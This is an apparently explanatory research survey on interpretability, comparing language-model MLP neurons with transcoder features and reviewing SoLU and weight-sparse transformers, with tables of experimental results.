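If g is 4 and u is 3, this gives (49 − 1)/4, or 12. If u is −3, it gives (1 − 49)/4, or −12. A strongly positive activation therefore goes with a large g + u, and a strongly negative one with a large g − u. These sums are the dot products of x with w_gate + w_up and w_gate − w_up, so the neuron has one input template for positive activations and another for negative ones.

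Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each sign of a neuron as a separate unit, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

The single template is an approximation that works only when g and u are similar in size. If g is 7 and u is 0, for example, g + u is 7 but the activation is zero. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers, the average input direction at strong activations roughly matched the prediction.

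Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, independently described the same two kinds of strong activation. They found that in many neurons the gate weights and the other input weights are nearly at right angles but still seem to concern the same concept. They call this "double checking", because the neuron responds strongly only if both readings are large. They also found neurons that matter when the gate reading is slightly below zero. Swish is negative there, which reverses the sign of the activation. Splitting neurons by sign doesn't capture this case.

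### Keeping only the strongest activations

A transcoder typically has a few dozen active features on each token, whereas most gated neurons have nonzero activations. To make the two comparable, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in each layer, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The pruned layer then has the form of a transcoder. They kept a fixed number per layer instead of applying one cutoff to every layer because activations in Qwen 3 models grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

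Mengyu Ye and colleagues had made a similar comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using a standard set of tests for SAEs. These are some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Explanation accuracy | Probing accuracy | Absorption (lower is better) | Removing a false correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
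| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Keeping only the ten strongest neurons made explanations almost as accurate as those for the learned features. But the last row shows that some of the tests are lenient, since an untrained model's neurons did better on probing than the trained model's ten strongest. The learned features remained clearly ahead only in the last column, a test based on Marks and colleagues' removal of the influence of gender from a classifier of professions.

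One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and found a clear pattern in 18 of the pruned neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to surface patterns such as a particular word.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well each set of units can substitute for the MLP layers. They measured how closely the output vector matched the original (reconstruction) and how closely the whole model's predictions did (replacement). In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons did badly on both, with worse reconstruction than predicting the average output. The researchers then trained one matrix per layer to adjust the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although the transcoders still reconstructed the output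 vector much better. The same happened in other models.

A transcoder may therefore use part of its capacity on details of the output that barely affect the predictions. The comparison favors the neurons, though, because the correcting matrices were trained partly to match the model's predictions, while the transcoders received no such adjustment.

### Features that match a single neuron

Similar scores don't show that neurons and transcoder features are the same. Ye and colleagues compared output vectors in one layer and found that only 3.2 percent of 16,384 transcoder features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron. For 66 percent, the best match was below 0.3. They considered two explanations, that the transcoder had broken neurons down into simpler parts or that it had learned features the layer doesn't have.

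Shabalin and Piotrowski compared input weights as well as output weights, and counted how often each feature was active. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both sets of weights have a cosine similarity above a threshold, 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same signed neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, two random directions would rarely have a similarity as high as 0.1. In most transcoders, the neuron features form a separate cluster. But a match at the threshold is far from exact, since at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

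The table shows nine of the transcoders. The middle columns use the 0.6 threshold at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two columns use the stricter 0.7 threshold and average over each half of the layers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Activations, first half | Activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
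| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5 | 47.1 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 24 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0 | 38.0 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.7 | 49.3 | 43 | 35 |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Counting the features in a dictionary, as Ye and colleagues did, therefore makes them look unimportant. The claim that they make up over half of the activations in late layers holds for most of the models at the looser threshold, but at the stricter one their share ranges from 14 to 59 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from near zero in the first layers to over half around the middle. The early layers are also where Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues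 had found word pairs spread over several neurons.

A neuron feature is usually active when its neuron is. For a typical neuron feature, if we pick one token where the feature is active and another where it isn't, the neuron is more active on the first at least 97.7 percent of the time. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, though, the feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron is among the 32 strongest neurons. The feature therefore keeps the neuron's direction but responds to a narrower range of text.

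These features also appear in circuits. In eight of the nine transcoders tested, they made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers, and discarding the less influential nodes hardly changed this share.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives another reason to expect such matches. It studies a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder recovered these vectors better than an SAE trained on the layer's output did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 percent higher.

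### Matching the layer's slopes

A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while relying on different inputs. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are equal throughout the training text, and the MLP uses only the first. A transcoder that uses only the second can produce the same outputs on that text. But if an experimenter changes the first coordinate alone, only the MLP's output will change.

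Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this with the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the change in each output coordinate for a tiny change in each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

J = d_1·e_1ᵀ + d_2·e_2ᵀ + …

Here e is a feature's input weights and d is its output weights. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between this table and the MLP's own was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. In late layers, the strongest neurons matched or exceeded the whole transcoder without any training.

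This follows partly from the definition, since a neuron feature has almost the same weights as a neuron, so its slopes are bound to resemble part of the layer's. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the other features, over 90 percent of the dictionary, will add so little. Even the whole transcoder reaches only 0.3. The test covers tiny changes, and the researchers did not check whether larger interventions on a transcoder feature affect the model as they would affect the transcoder.

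Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps in a model's computation. In two of them, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers don't reflect what the model does.

### Which features return after retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether transcoders share the SAEs' sensitivity to random seeds. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed. Each transcoder kept the 64 most active features on each token. They counted a feature as recurring if its input and output weights both had a close match in the other transcoder.

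| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78 percent) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62 percent) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48 percent) |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 recurring features, for a total of 22,000. That total is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, but fewer than half of the recurring features in the larger dictionary were neuron features.

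Non-neuron features also changed less in training. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, the input weights of a typical non-neuron feature still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with near zero for neuron features. This resembles Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs with partly random dictionaries do well on many tests.

JumpReLU transcoders, which activate a feature whenever its input passes a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number active, gave a different result. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features did not match a neuron. Most of its active features had also moved far from their starting values. The researchers have no explanation for the recurring features that don't match neurons. The conclusion that little besides neuron features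 is stable therefore applies mainly to transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Most of the published transcoders they studied are JumpReLU.

The number of matches also depends on how the transcoder is initialized. When the researchers set the initial input weights to neuron directions, the share of features whose input weights had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and reconstruction was nearly as accurate. Very different dictionaries can therefore approximate the same layer about equally well.

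### Neurons for the position in a line

Two earlier discoveries let the researchers check whether known mechanisms look different in neurons and in transcoder features. One came from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the usual width, and work out whether the next word fits.

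In the model's first layers, Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that each cover a range of positions in the line. On one token, for example, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active. Because the ranges overlap, the combination of active features gives an estimate of the character count. The ranges also grow wider along the line. The 2015 line-length cell, in contrast, tracked the position with a single declining value. When they replaced the part of the stream that holds the count with its average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about the line break.

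Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in Gemma 3 4B, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to widths of 30 to 80 characters. They plotted the activity of features and neurons against the position in the line. Of the eight transcoder features with the cleanest peaks in layer 20, seven followed the curve of a single neuron. One of these seven matched its neuron in activity but not in weights. The eighth feature's curve was similar to those of hundreds of neurons, but none had matching weights.

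Across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser test for a peak were neuron features, a much smaller share than seven out of eight. The researchers think the looser test let in many features without a real peak. The features in Claude came from its first layers, while those in Gemma appeared around layers 18 to 26, so the Gemma result doesn't show that Claude's features are neurons.

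### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The other mechanism is addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February, although it could in principle count around a circle of 12 months. When they inserted the part of the stream that holds the sum in "6+8=" while the model processed a question about months, it tended to answer February.

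To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies in this part of the stream. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed their threshold. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86 percent. This is evidence that the 28 neurons are necessary and nearly sufficient for what the layer contributes to addition. There was no such combined evidence for the sentiment neuron.

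The neurons' activity repeats as the sum grows, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so different neurons indicate the sum's remainder when divided by different numbers. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate an even number, those with period 10 a last digit of 2, and those with period 20 a remainder of 2, which leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82. The neurons with longer periods narrow this down further. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers with the wrong parity.

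In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use the gate for one of the two numbers and the other reading for the second. Each of these neurons detects a combination of the two numbers, and a single input template partly hides this.

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to the same part of the stream. The transcoder with the most matches had 87. Removing the contributions of all 87 from the MLP's output lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, close to the 23.6 percent that remained without the 28 neurons. Of the 87 features, 63 had output vectors close to that of one of these neurons, and their activity over pairs of numbers looked much like the neurons' activity.

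Removing only these 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points. The 24 therefore probably carry part of the same signal, which the model can do without as long as the rest is intact, although the researchers call them artifacts of incomplete training. The addition case shows that the transcoder found the neurons' mechanism, but it doesn't show that each of the transcoder's features there is a neuron.

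The researchers also used neurons to study a behavior whose mechanism nobody had described. Gemma 3 27B often writes replies that sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers traced a circuit and had a language model pick out 41 neurons related to emotion or apology. Reversing and amplifying these neurons' output weights reduced the share of conversations rated as clearly frustrated from 66 to 31 percent, while scores on two general tests stayed the same. They report no comparison with transcoder features or other neurons, so it is unclear how much the choice of these 41 mattered.

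### Word pairs, weak activations and the color red

Transcoder features have a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best separated it from phrases containing only one of the words. The passage that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with none for the chosen neurons.

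Neurons did carry the information. In the first layer, a probe using one neuron scored 0.891, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and a probe using eight scored 0.991. As in the earlier work on word pairs, a few neurons together identify something that no single neuron isolates. The advantage also depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder found the pair in 21.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for an ordinary transcoder.

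This result weakens one piece of evidence in favor of neurons. On the 113 probing tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, single neurons beat single dictionary features on average in all nine comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 tasks and worse on 15. But the word pairs show that a neuron can score well on such a task even when the concept never appears in its top passage. The researchers conclude that probing can't determine which units represent a concept.

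Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are less active. In another test, a language model received ten passages for each of two units and had to match a further passage to the correct unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations. This agrees with the earlier finding that descriptions of Llama's neurons succeed mainly at strong activations.

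A prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" shows what a transcoder can do with such neurons. Three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to various colors, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted" and "teddy". None of them stands for red alone. One transcoder had two features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". Each was roughly a weighted sum of a few neurons, and for one of them the formula was

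0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colors) + two smaller terms

This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's output vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. A different transcoder for the same model had no feature for red alone in its circuit, and one of its features mixed "red" and "transparent" just as the neuron does. The researchers aren't sure that the model represents red as a separate feature, since a transcoder can build an interpretable combination that the model never uses.

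Their comparisons use automated measures without systematic human evaluation, and mostly cover English text and base models, which have not been trained as assistants. The 13 transcoders imitate dense models, in which every neuron in a layer takes part on every token. Many of the largest open models instead use a mixture of experts, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and runs only a few groups on each token. Such a layer can have far more neurons, and in Gemma 4 26B the best single neuron's top passage contained the word pair in 20.1 percent of cases, much more often than in the dense models. A transcoder for one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B matched only about a quarter of the layer's 131,584 neurons. The researchers advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which rules out transcoders for these mixture-of-experts models.

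## Training models so that their neurons are readable

Transcoders leave a model as it is and learn new units to describe it. Researchers can also train the model differently, so that its own neurons are easier to read. They have tried this by changing the nonlinearity in the MLP layers and by removing most of the model's connections. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which developers build for efficiency, may also be somewhat easier to read.

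### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP layer's usual nonlinearity. The standard one, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), so a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. They used softmax instead of the sigmoid. Softmax divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer and gives the largest inputs most of it:

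SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For a layer of four neurons, this gives

(4, 0, 0, 0) → about (4, 0, 0, 0)

(4, 1, 4, 1) → about (2, 0, 2, 0)

(1, 1, 1, 1) → (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

A feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favor giving a feature its own neuron.

With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. With an added LayerNorm, a step that rescales the layer's activations, models with up to 50 billion parameters matched ordinary models of nearly the same size.

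Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without it, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance.

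The researchers worried that the LayerNorm that restored performance might also undo some of SoLU's effect. It turns (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0) into the same vector, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can regain its size if no other neuron is strongly active. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result fits the suspicion that the model was still using superposition in its weaker activations. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could miss those features and wrongly conclude that they understood the layer.

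Elhage and colleagues wrote in a later note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Clean strong activations reveal little about weak ones, especially in a model designed to make the strong ones clean.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. After each training step, the OpenAI team kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

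A sparse autoencoder's features are rarely active, but each can still interact with thousands of others. Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that setting most weights to zero guarantees that the interactions are sparse too. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates also have a special role that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

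The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues froze the weights and trained an on-off switch for every node. A node could be a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training text. They trained the switches to reduce both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on, then kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the right answer typically has a probability of about 86 percent.

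These averages contain much less information about the task than the averages over similar sentences that Arora and colleagues used, so the circuits must compute more of the answer. When a sparse and a dense model had the same training loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

### How a sparse model closes a string

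The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It starts with two neurons in the first MLP layer. Neuron 985 is positive on both single and double opening marks, while neuron 460 is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.

An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second as its value, which the head copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies the value from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single mark. The circuit needs two neurons because the key has to be the same for single and double marks, while the value has to differ.

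The LSTM's quotation cell had to hold its value through every character of the quotation, whereas this circuit leaves the information at the opening mark and retrieves it when needed. The evidence for the circuit is stronger than for the cell, because the team ablated the circuit and tested their descriptions of its nodes by changing activations.

Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. A clear example is the coordinate that the head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team acknowledge that they picked it for its clarity.

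### A bracket counter that takes averages

In a second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head becomes active only if the average is high enough.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did so even with nothing pruned. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. As expected from the circuit, putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the sparse model close the list with two brackets.

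This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the four main parts of the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### The cost, and a link to dense models

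Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights can't use the fast method that chips have for multiplying dense matrices. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with that method but only about 60 trillion on other work. The team think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

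Making a model sparser without changing its size gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the team had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. The training objective rewarded matching the dense model's predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

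One test used a four-layer dense model and a double-quoted string. The researchers changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model, whose probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" as "while True", had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's own activations, so this approach again describes a dense model through learned units.

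### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but four findings suggest that pruning can produce mechanisms the original model doesn't use.

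Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "when" after a phrase about a girl and "is" after a phrase about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he" as the answers, took about ten nodes.

In the circuit for the sensible version, an attention head attended evenly to all the words, while in the intact model it attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the intact model but negative on female names in the pruned one.

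The fourth finding is that many of the 77 successful circuits relied on a shortcut. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person, but these circuits chose the opposite of the second person's gender. This worked during pruning because Drori used sentences in which the two people differed in gender. When both people had the same gender, these circuits failed almost completely, while the intact model was right on 81 percent of sentences.

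Deleting nodes can create behavior because the deleted nodes may have been canceling the effects of others. Suppose 50 nodes each add 1 to the score of a nonsense answer and 50 each subtract 1. These effects sum to zero in the intact model, but a circuit that keeps ten of the first group and none of the second raises the score by 10. The final rescaling step makes this easier because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling then magnifies what remains. When Drori held the scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

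Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful. With averages, though, the pronoun task took around 100 nodes. One commenter on the post had generally found smaller circuits with averages in their own experiments, but called the evidence about changed nodes "very crisp". Another had seen similar problems in related work and suspected them in recent research on neurons too. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

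The criticism is most serious for the comparison of circuit sizes, because the pruning method produced the circuits in both kinds of model. It affects the bracket circuit less, because that circuit correctly predicted mistakes of the unpruned model. It probably also affects the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues less, because their method ranks neurons by estimated influence rather than searching for a combination that solves the task, although they still deleted many neurons at once. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training.

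### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights without any pruning. They deleted a weight, found the places in ordinary text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write short programs to identify such places. They then restored the weight only where a program predicted that it mattered. The program passed if this undid at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

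The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose programs passed on text the language model hadn't seen. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten samples:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, while the first model was trained on code and Pythia on varied text. Sparse training also helped in this comparison, and because the test deletes only one weight at a time, combinations of deleted nodes can't explain the result. Even so, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short description.

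### Gates and experts in ordinary models

Developers rarely choose an architecture for readability, but some common designs may make neurons easier to read. Gating could make neurons more selective, though it also lets one neuron respond to different things with positive and negative activations. The small circuits in Llama don't settle whether gating helps, because Llama also differs from the older Pythia models in size and training.

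There is more evidence on mixture-of-experts models. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an improvement in matching word pairs, to 20.1 percent, in Gemma 4 26B A4B. Each layer of this model has 92,224 neurons, over four times as many as a layer of the largest dense Gemma 3 model, but runs only 7,744 of them on any token. The improvement could come from having more neurons to choose from or from running each one on a narrower range of text, and results from one model aren't enough to tell which.

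In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, by training probes on one to 64 neurons to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code. The mixture models had the largest advantage when the probe could use only one neuron, and models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts tended to do better. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. This suggests that the total number of parameters isn't the main reason for the mixture models' advantage. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found less mixing of features in toy networks with experts, though only on artificial data.

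The probing method favors the mixture models because it picks the best result from every expert in every layer, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. Also, as the word pairs showed, a good probe score doesn't prove that a neuron stands for the concept.

Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that the model routes to it. If an expert receives code but no recipes, a neuron that would respond to both seems to have only one meaning. The test therefore makes the neurons' weights seem more selective than they are, but it fairly describes what the neurons do in the running model. Routing can restrict the inputs in the same way as studying only Python code did in Gurnee and colleagues' imagined model.
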